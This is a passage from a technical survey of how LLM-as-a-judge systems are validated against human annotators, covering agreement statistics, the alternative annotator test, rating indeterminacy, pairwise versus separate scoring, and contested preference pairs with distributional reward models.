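where κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three people, and μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the people themselves. Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if z lay between −1 and 1, and 23 judges qualified. Another four had a z above 1, meaning that they agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

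The team called these four judges "super-consistent" and gave two possible explanations, which its data could not distinguish. The judges might be more reliable than any one person, or they might miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. A judge can easily get such a score by always giving the majority's answer. In the worked example, that judge would agree with each person 84% of the time, while people would agree with each other 68% of the time.

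The z-scores are not very reliable, because three people form only three pairs, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The leading judge's kappa of 0.813 is also barely above the stated human average of 0.801. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since GPT-4.1 has a z-score of +0.41 even though its kappa of 0.792 is below that average. Each judge's score was also the average of two prompts, which removes some of the noise that remains in a single person's mark.

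### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the question of whether a judge may replace a person into a statistical test. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others, for example by matching more of their labels.
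2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person, the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε. The cost allowance, ε, is the disadvantage that researchers accept because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the alternative is an expert, 0.15 for a skilled annotator and 0.1 for a crowdworker.
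4. Repeat for every person, and correct for the number of tests so that false wins don't pile up.
5. Accept the judge if its winning rate, the share of people it beats in these tests, is at least one half.

The statistic in step 3 is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρ_person − ρ_judge, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. A strongly negative t is a win for the judge.

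Suppose that out of 100 items, the judge and the person do equally well on 70, the judge does better on 12 and the person does better on 18. Then ρ_judge is 0.82, ρ_person is 0.88 and s is about 0.55. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −2.6 and the judge wins easily before the correction in step 4. With an allowance of 0.1, t is −0.7 and it doesn't win. The judge does slightly worse than the person whichever allowance is used, so a "win" means that it is good enough given what it costs.

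Calderon and colleagues tried six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but none passed on MT-Bench. Results also varied within a task. When judging photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

Calderon and colleagues also proved that, when the labels are categories, a judge gets a perfect score by always giving the majority's label, because it then does at least as well as every person on every item. A judge that reproduced the split of votes would score lower. For subjective tasks, they suggest a modified version of the test that gives minority opinions more influence.

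### Data without shared annotators

The test needs people who have each labelled many of the same items. Large preference datasets rarely have them, because each worker judges only a few pairs. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that needs several labels per item but no record of who gave them. Eleven of the paper's 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier test.

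Their method repeats a small experiment hundreds of times. Each round draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these panels (R_h), swaps one human label per item for the judge's and computes alpha again (R_m). The judge passes if

R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

is above zero in at least 95% of rounds. The last term allows the swap to increase disagreement by up to 10%. (For panels larger than three the allowance shrinks, since one label in ten matters less than one in three.)

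On MultiPref, the dataset with four verdicts on each pair, the human labellers' alpha was only 0.28, so the test allowed a drop of about 0.07. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panels' alpha to 0.33, while swapping in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, a much larger drop than the test allowed.

Across 18 models and all 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with one standard prompting method and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were usually enough. One image dataset has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the pass/fail results against accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

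A drawback of the allowance is that it grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, as it is in several of their preference datasets.

A judge that passes may also reflect the views of only some labellers. When Omar and colleagues simulated labellers in two camps, a judge that followed the larger camp usually passed, while one that followed the smaller camp rarely passed when the larger camp dominated. For studies where differences of opinion matter, they propose either testing each group separately or also failing judges that raise the panel's agreement too much. The second rule would change many results, since the judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes.

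### Comparing two separate pools of raters

Wong and colleagues extended kappa to compare two pools of raters with no members in common, such as crowdworkers who label a dataset and experts who later label it again. Their cross-kappa, κ_x, uses the same formula as weighted kappa but compares only ratings from different pools. When each pool gives one categorical label per item, it reduces to Cohen's kappa.

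Disagreement within either pool drags cross-kappa down, even if the two pools see the items in the same way on average. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by each pool's agreement with itself:

normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(reliability of pool 1 × reliability of pool 2)

Suppose agreement is 0.36 among crowdworkers, 0.49 among experts, and 0.38 between the two groups. The highest agreement to expect between the groups is √(0.36 × 0.49) = 0.42, and dividing 0.38 by this maximum gives a normalised value of 0.90. The two groups' average ratings of the items therefore agree closely, although individual raters differ a lot.

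Wong and colleagues built the measure for groups of people and tested it on four million judgments of facial expressions from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. It would also suit a comparison between a panel of people and repeated runs of a judge, but agreement between those runs mostly reflects repetition, including repeated mistakes, whereas two people who agree have at least judged separately. When Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet decide 20 times whether one sentence followed from another, its runs agreed at 0.96 or more, against about 0.7 for people. When it rated the coherence and relevance of summaries, its runs agreed at about 0.8, against 0.55 and 0.40 for people.

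### Disputed items

Elangovan and colleagues showed that an LLM judge can seem better or worse than people depending on which items are compared. In one of their datasets, five people each decided whether one sentence followed from another. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet and their majority label, so the judge seemed to equal them. On the most disputed 16% of items, the judge seemed far better, with an alpha of 0.37 compared with 0.04 for the people. On the 58% where all five people agreed, it was clearly worse, with an alpha of 0.83 compared with their 1.00.

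Some researchers have concluded that noisy human labels make automated raters falsely appear to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Even random answers can look good on disputed items. If two people give different answers to a yes/no question, a coin flip always matches one of them, so it agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other.

However, sorting items by human agreement would produce this pattern even if the judge were a person. Suppose a fourth person, as good as the other three, joined the earlier example. Where the three are unanimous, they agree with each other 100% of the time by definition, and the fourth agrees with them 79% of the time. Where they split two to one, only a third of the pairs among them agree, while the fourth agrees with the majority 68% of the time. The fourth person would therefore look worse than the others on unanimous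 items and twice as good on split ones.

He, Shan and colleagues, in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026), tried to separate this effect from the quality of the judge. They reanalysed three collections of human ratings from software engineering: summaries of code, with three ratings each; messages in which programmers describe a change to their code, with six; and short pieces of code that nine students had rated for readability. After sorting the items into high, partial and low human agreement, they calculated within each group

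matched gap = α(each person, median of the others) − α(judge, median of everyone)

Each person is held out in turn, so people and the judge are both compared with a pooled label that excludes their own rating. A positive gap means that people matched the pooled label better than the judge did. The table gives four of the results.

| Items | Judge with pooled label | People with one another | Held-out person with the others |
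|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all 124 pieces of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Does the message explain why the code changed? All 400 messages | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Same question, the 200 most disputed messages | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Does the summary cover the code's content? The 68 most disputed Python summaries | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Going by the first two columns, the judge scores higher in every row. Compared with the held-out person, however, the judge scores lower in the first two rows, and its lead in the third shrinks to 0.06, which could be chance. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out person in all nine of the team's comparisons, although the difference for readability was within the margin of error.

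The judge's lead in the last row remained, so He and colleagues tested whether selecting disputed items had caused it. They put a person in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed about it. The person "beat" the other two by 0.39, while GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, beat them by only 0.30. For the messages, which had six raters, they used three raters to identify the disputed items and the other three to supply the ratings. GPT-4's lead on the "why" question then shrank to 0.03.

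Pooling and selection are enough to explain the judges' apparent superiority on disputed items, but their weakness on clear items was a more robust finding. When only the other five raters decided which messages were clear, the held-out person's agreement fell from a guaranteed 1.00 to 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why, and GPT-4's was still significantly lower on both. Elangovan and colleagues were therefore right that a good overall score can hide failures on easy items.

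He and colleagues also tried out GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the original judges, along with two systems that each combine several judgments from a smaller model. None of the five beat the older judges in more than four of the nine comparisons, though the two combined systems matched the held-out person on readability. The team reused the original studies' prompts word for word, which may have held the newer models back.

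### A single score, and what it leaves out

For anyone who needs to rank judges, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), on which random scoring gets 0 and typical agreement between people gets 1. For each item it uses three average distances between ratings: H between two people, J between the judge and a person, and R between a random scorer and a person. The random scorer uses each mark as often as people do overall. Then

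HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H), with w = R − H, or 0 if that is negative

He and colleagues give an example with a five-point scale on which people use all the marks equally often:

| Three people's ratings | H | R | Weight w | Judge's rating | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | no effect |

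The judge's score is 2.67/4.44, or 0.60, so it closes 60% of the distance between random scoring and human agreement.

GPT-4 scored 0.87 on why a change was made, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76. When rating how concise summaries of Java code were, all three new models scored below zero, which is worse than random, but they scored between 0.21 and 0.33 on the same question for Python. He and colleagues don't explain the difference. The models and the raters may have understood "concise" differently, but an agreement score can't show whether they did.

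The weights favour items on which people agree. Between 4% and 34% of items, depending on the collection and the question, have no effect on the score. This weighting is sensible for ranking judges, but it removes the contested items, where labellers' interpretive choices matter most.

Elangovan and colleagues instead kept the disagreement between human raters. Their measure groups items by the median human rating and compares the distributions of human and judge ratings in each group, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Plotting the distributions showed that one judge, Mistral Large, almost never gave summaries a 5 for coherence, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of them. But because the measure compares groups of items, a judge could match the human distribution in every group while giving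 the high ratings to the wrong summaries.

### Agreement for different reasons

None of these measures can show that two raters agree for the same reason. Suppose a labeller always picks the more accurate of two responses and a judge always picks the longer one. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in 85 of 100 pairs, they agree on those 85. If each rater picks the first response half the time, kappa is 0.70, well above the usual level between people judging preferences. The judge could easily qualify as an acceptable replacement for a panel of such labellers, each making occasional mistakes, under any of the tests above.

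Raters who pick the same response may also differ in what they thought of the one they rejected. One may have found both responses reasonable (a wider response set), and the other only one. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the 85% figure more precise. To distinguish the labeller's judgments from the judge's, researchers need pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate.

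## How the form of the question shapes the answer

Suppose a labeller has to say, yes or no, whether the tenant's firm letter is safe advice. Both answers are defensible, because the letter does what the tenant asked but withholding rent can lead to eviction. The labeller picks one, and a judge that also rates both as defensible may pick the other. An agreement score then counts this as a disagreement about the letter, although the two differ only in which defensible answer they picked.

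### From a set of reasonable answers to one pick

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied this problem in a paper that they first circulated as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. In their model, each rater has a response set, which contains every answer the rater would accept as reasonable after careful thought. The rater may misreport that set through inattention, and then picks one answer from it. For a single item,

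O = F(Eθ)

- θ lists the share of raters who hold each possible response set. A yes/no question has three: only Yes, only No, and both. (This θ has nothing to do with the tie parameter in the Rao–Kupper model.)
- E is a table of error rates, such as the chance that a rater who would accept both answers on reflection reports only Yes. If nobody makes errors, E changes nothing.
- F is a table of selection rules. It gives the chance that a rater with a certain response set picks each answer, so it matters only for sets with more than one answer.
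- O is the share of raters who pick each answer. A forced choice records nothing else.

Suppose every rater finds both Yes and No reasonable for some item and picks Yes 80% of the time. Without errors, the votes split 80–20. If one rater in ten overlooks the case for No, those 10% answer Yes, as do 80% of the other 90%, so Yes gets 82% of the votes.

Researchers can't work backwards from the split to the answers that raters find acceptable. An 80–20 split also arises if 80% of raters accept only Yes, 20% accept only No and nobody sees any ambiguity. Even if researchers knew that undecided raters pick Yes 80% of the time, the split would fit any share of undecided raters from none to all, as long as the rest divided 80–20. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the question has a separate option for every possible set, such as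 a "maybe" that means "both".

In the model, everyone with the same response set for an item follows the same selection rule, but one real labeller might choose by length when in doubt and another by tone. The pick is also a side effect of the format in this model, although a labeller can find two answers reasonable and still think one better.

### A judge that misses the ambiguity can score higher

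Suppose people and two judges answer the question "Is this response safe?" for many responses. For 60% of the responses, only one answer is reasonable, and the people and both judges all give it. For the other 40%, both answers are reasonable, and people pick Yes 80% of the time. On these responses, Judge A detects the ambiguity but picks Yes only 20% of the time, while Judge B does not detect it and always picks Yes.

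| Compared with one person | Agreement on ambiguous responses | Agreement on all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% | 73% |
| Another person | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% | 87% |
| Judge B | 80% | 92% |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on forced-choice agreement, despite having a poorer understanding of the responses. Pooling the votes widens the gap. The majority of a large panel would answer Yes to every ambiguous item, so judge B would match the pooled label 100% of the time and judge A 68% of the time.

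Judge B is better at predicting which box people will tick, but it is the wrong choice for a company that wants to hold back any response a reasonable person could call unsafe, because it lets every ambiguous response through. Judge A holds back 80% of the ambiguous responses when it answers yes or no, and all of them when it lists every reasonable answer.

Comparing the full split of votes doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, 40% of people accept only Yes, 50% accept only No, and 10% accept both and pick No. Over repeated runs, one judge accepts only No 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time it accepts both and picks Yes. Its votes split 40% Yes to 60% No, the same as people's, although it never accepts only Yes. A second judge accepts only Yes, only No, or both in the same proportions as people, but picks Yes when it accepts both. Its votes split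 50–50, so it looks worse than the first judge.

### Choosing among real judges

In the published version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices led to judges that performed up to 31% worse than those the team chose by comparing response sets. (The early version put the figure at 34%, but for five models and a single task, rating toxicity.)

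In a draft study covering eight models, each judge rated every item ten times when told to give the single best answer and ten times when told to give every answer that could reasonably apply. The tasks included rating the fluency, relevance and factual consistency of text. The study measured how well each judge blocked the same outputs that people would block, and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a property such as toxicity.

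The team could then calculate how often a judge that had picked the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also accept the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this rate ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. Judges therefore differ in how they resolve ambiguity, so human labellers cannot match all of them.

The experiments do not show which judges people resemble, because the human raters made only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried values across the range they had seen in the judges. How much a poor choice of measure matters depends on this assumed rate. When the rate was low, selecting judges by comparing the full split of their votes with people's gave results nearly as good as selecting them by response sets. The gap became noticeable at a rate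 of about 0.2 to 0.3. Selecting judges by measures based on the majority's pick gave worse results even at low rates.

The errors also varied by task. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest kappa also estimated shares best. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on one comparison of vote splits, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

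In simulations with 50 artificial judges, the choice of agreement measure made little difference when human raters and judges leaned the same way on ambiguous items. When they leaned in opposite ways, selecting judges with majority-based measures led to poor choices. Careless errors by raters distorted the ranking of judges less, because every judge was compared with the same human ratings, errors included.

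### Separate scores and direct comparisons

An LLM judge can score two responses separately or compare them side by side, and the two formats can give different verdicts on the same pair. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses both ways and checked the results against a reference score for each response.

| | Separate scores from 0 to 100 | Direct comparison with a tie option |
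|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when neither tied the pair | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In the last row, a judge that always chose the response with the higher reference score would get 100%.

Most of the ties arose because GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, so many responses of different quality received the same one. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score when it rated them separately, but their reference scores differed. When it compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random picks. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

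These results probably overstate the benefit of direct comparison, because 500 of the pairs compare an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg also took the reference scores from an earlier evaluation project, so the results are at best indirect evidence of how well GPT-5 would match human labellers.

Scoring responses separately can also make a judge look better at choosing between them than it is. In a test with four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. A judge can therefore get a decent overall correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get good responses, but this doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt.

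In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found a similar mismatch but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each and also scored every response 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges often picked a winner when comparing the responses directly. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison can produce a winner even when the judge has little or no preference.

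The verdicts were not very stable either. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median pair had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate was above 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

The small gaps in score are weak evidence that the responses were equally good. Yagubyan deliberately chose strong responses, and they averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a gap. The study also has no human verdicts to compare with the judge's. A judge that picks the same response in 48 of 50 runs may have detected a difference that its scores don't show, or it may have broken a tie the same way each time. Landesberg's results support the first explanation where the difference is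 large. On close pairs, GPT-5 was right only two-thirds of the time, so some of its picks may have been little better than guesses.

Labellers usually compare responses side by side. When an LLM judge scores each response separately, some of its disagreement with labellers may come from the difference in format rather than from the judge. A reward model also scores responses separately, but its scores have many decimal places and almost never tie, so it picks a winner however small the difference.

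### The range of the scale

Even the endpoints of a rating scale can affect agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike a rank correlation, falls if one rater is consistently harsher than another.

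The average human rating and the average model rating agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The 0–100 scale came in between, so the result doesn't support a general rule that shorter scales are better. The best scale also differed between benchmarks. The students' and the models' averages were both highly reliable on every scale, so two reliable panels can still use the same scale differently.

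Li and colleagues also checked whether each model scored consistently across the three scales, after converting all scores to a range of 0 to 1. The models were consistent when they rated how similar two sentences were or how toxic a statement was, but much less so when they rated chatbot responses and summaries. Some of this inconsistency may be due to the models running at a temperature of 1, which makes their output vary between runs.

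### Instructions that produce ties

Developers often tell judges to ignore superficial features such as length or formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether judges that follow such instructions can still detect real differences in quality.

Researchers took answers to questions that require facts from several sources and made a copy of each, adding source labels and other citation-like formatting but no new content. A judge should call such a pair a tie. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the copy with the added formatting 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Stricter prompts turned most of these verdicts into ties.

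The team then gave the judges 100 pairs in which both responses reached the right answer, but one, which had citations, omitted or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the more complete response in 91 pairs. When prompted to put correctness first, Claude picked that response 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and both called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, the rate fell to 11% for Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.5. The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one response had a wrong answer, so a test for bias and obvious mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

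Zhao and colleagues interpret a tie differently depending on the pair. A tie is correct if the responses have the same content, and it may be reasonable if people see no clear winner either. If people reliably prefer one response, a tie means the judge has missed a real difference. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude called 42 of the 100 pairs a tie, but the annotators had done so for only about five of those 42.

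Whether all of these ties are mistakes depends on what "correctness" covers. If it covers only the final answer, a tie is the right verdict for such a pair. The annotators' preferences reflect a broader standard that includes the supporting steps. Some distinctions may therefore be lost because of how the judges interpret the criterion, rather than because they can't detect the difference. The strictest prompt, which Zhao and colleagues intended as a stress test, pushes judges towards ties by design.

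The judges recovered the lost distinctions when Zhao and colleagues split the task in two. In the first call, the model rewrote the responses as plain records of their answers, reasoning and missing support, and in the second it compared the records. The judges then picked the more complete response in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. The method costs more than five times as much as a single call. The team also acknowledges that the first step may do part of the judging, because it lists missing support explicitly.

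### Asking for every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" or tie option where possible, and otherwise asking people and judges for every answer they consider reasonable. They then calculate the share of raters who accept each answer and average the squared differences between people and the judge. In the two-judge example, judge A would have no error, while judge B would be wrong about No on every ambiguous item.

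How much extra effort raters need depends on the question. Accepting both answers to a yes/no question may be easier than choosing between them, but with a long list of options, raters must decide about each one separately. Researchers also need several ratings per item to estimate how many people accept each answer. A "maybe" option can reduce the number of ratings needed. In the team's simulations, one rating per item on a task with an option for every response set led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on a task without all those options.

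Response sets also leave raters to decide how weak an answer can be before it stops being reasonable. A cautious judge might accept both answers far more often than people do. Response sets alone don't show how people break ties, so finding out requires the same people to answer in both formats.

The main obstacle is that most existing preference data come from forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then using that sample to estimate the selection rule F for the rest. In their experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets. But they constructed the human response sets by assuming one fixed rate per task, so the test could not show what happens when people settle one pair by length and the next by tone. With an old dataset, new raters would also have to stand in for the original labellers,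 who may have broken ties differently.

If researchers have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing how human votes are distributed on each item with how the judge's answers are distributed when it is asked repeatedly. This requires several human votes per item, which most of InstructGPT's comparisons don't have.

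## Contested items and ties: humans and graders on the same items

Two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have several human votes on each item. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the individual votes to find pairs on which labellers disagreed, then checked how reward models and LLM judges treated them.

### What labellers disagree about

In MultiPref, the team called a pair contested if its four labellers disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs were contested. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately, so the team inferred preferences from the difference between each person's two scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a strong one. In that dataset, 24% of pairs were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15%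 of HelpSteer2 pairs, some labellers strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

Three of the researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. One pair can have several.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
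| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | A harder or easier account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to discuss physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
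| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two objections to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mistake that some labellers missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Labellers as a group tend to favour longer responses, but individuals differ widely, so a reward model that has learned a bonus for length matches the preferences of some labellers and not others. Errors are the only cause that is clearly a matter of fact. However, the researchers assigned the causes from their own reading of the pairs, and their agreement was only moderate when the whole list of causes had to match (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

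### Reward models on contested pairs

The team trained small reward models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama 3 8B, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs with votes from the same pool of labellers. Some versions learned from pooled labels and others from every vote.

Contested pairs have sizeable score gaps, though the gaps would be small if the scores reflected the votes. For one model trained to predict the pooled HelpSteer2 scores directly, the gap averaged 1.57 points where labellers agreed on a winner, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 where labellers had strong preferences in both directions. It was still 0.86 where most labellers saw a tie.

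Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry models less confident, as the theory of split votes predicts. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average probability assigned to the model's favoured response fell from 79% to 67%. But it also fell from 66% to 58% on pairs that labellers agreed were ties, and the contested pairs were no easier to distinguish from the rest than before.

The team measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote. On HelpSteer2, both versions scored between 0.48 and 0.49. Two larger reward models trained on HelpSteer2, Skywork and Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, which had a different panel of labellers.

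A score below 0.5 means that the gaps were, if anything, larger on contested pairs. One likely reason is that people form strong opposing preferences when two responses differ visibly, for example when one has 356 words and the other has 53. A reward model that favours one kind of response will score the two far apart.

### A reward with a spread

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single number. The distribution represents the different values that labellers would put on the response. The difference between two responses' rewards then predicts how many labellers will choose each option. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference for A. The cut-offs for B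 are the same but negative.

Suppose the average difference is 1 in favour of A for two different pairs, but the spread is larger for one of them:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Strongly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

A standard reward model could give both pairs the same gap of 1, although labellers mildly agree about one and are badly divided over the other. The distributional model learns from all the votes, and training pushes its predicted percentages towards the real ones. To flag contested pairs, the team looks for large spreads combined with a small difference in means:

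|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

The lower this value, the more likely people are to disagree about the pair. The team chose the weight λ using a separate set of pairs.

On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 to 0.615, a gain of 0.16, and the model predicted individual labellers' choices about as accurately as before (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the best version predicted how many labellers would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flagged responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC of 0.648 was also 0.16 above the best standard model's, but its accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

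These models still put the pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Some of that error is unavoidable, because four votes are a poor guide to whether a pair is contested. If 80% of the wider population prefer one response, four labellers will still vote unanimously 41% of the time.

The training data also matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed reward models that predict a mean and a spread, but trained them only on which response won. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model that way, it reached an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, with accuracy of only 53% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues' own version also trains on ties and the strength of each preference.

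### LLM judges on contested pairs

The team also gave the pairs to an LLM judge, using a standard prompt that allows ties. The judge had not trained on this panel's labels. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked a winner.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Labellers agree on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
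| Strong preferences in both directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared ties more often when labellers agreed that neither response was better, but it picked a winner about as often on the most divisive pairs as on pairs where labellers agreed on one. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties. That is debatable, since a judge asked for the better response can reasonably choose the one that 60% of people prefer. But a benchmark then gives that verdict as much weight as a unanimous one.

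On contested MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons, while those that flatly stated an inability to comply lost 71%. The team gives no matching percentages for the labellers, so the judge may have agreed or disagreed with most of them.

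Preferences like these can affect a model's ranking. The team used its distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others did not, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response every time. On six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five. A developer whose model refuses or asks for clarification by policy would lose points on the prompts where people disagree about that policy.

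### How often people and judges declare ties

People often declare ties when they can. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes on Chatbot Arena, and about twice that for closely matched models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that never changed. Voters called both responses bad in about 17% of these votes.

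Voters' standard for a "both are bad" vote also changed over time. In repeated comparisons of the same two unchanged models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties stayed the same, and in 2024 so did the stronger model's share of the decisive votes. The "both are bad" share rose even among repeat votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. A grader that learned only which response won should be largely unaffected, but one that learned which responses are acceptable would apply the standard from the year its labels were collected.

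LLM judges can declare far fewer ties than people. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-turn conversations from Search Arena, a sister site of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. GPT-4.1 called 4.25% of these comparisons a tie, whereas visitors to the site had called 20.5% a tie and another 11.4% "both bad".

Much of this difference probably comes from the instructions. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, and it offered no option for two bad responses. A visitor could call a tie between two quite different answers that were equally useful. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 declared a tie in about 2% of the comparisons where the visitor had picked a winner and about 9% of those where the visitor had not. Its ties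 therefore partly matched the visitors' judgments, but it applied a much stricter standard. Where the visitor had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same response 66% of the time and the other response in nearly all the rest.

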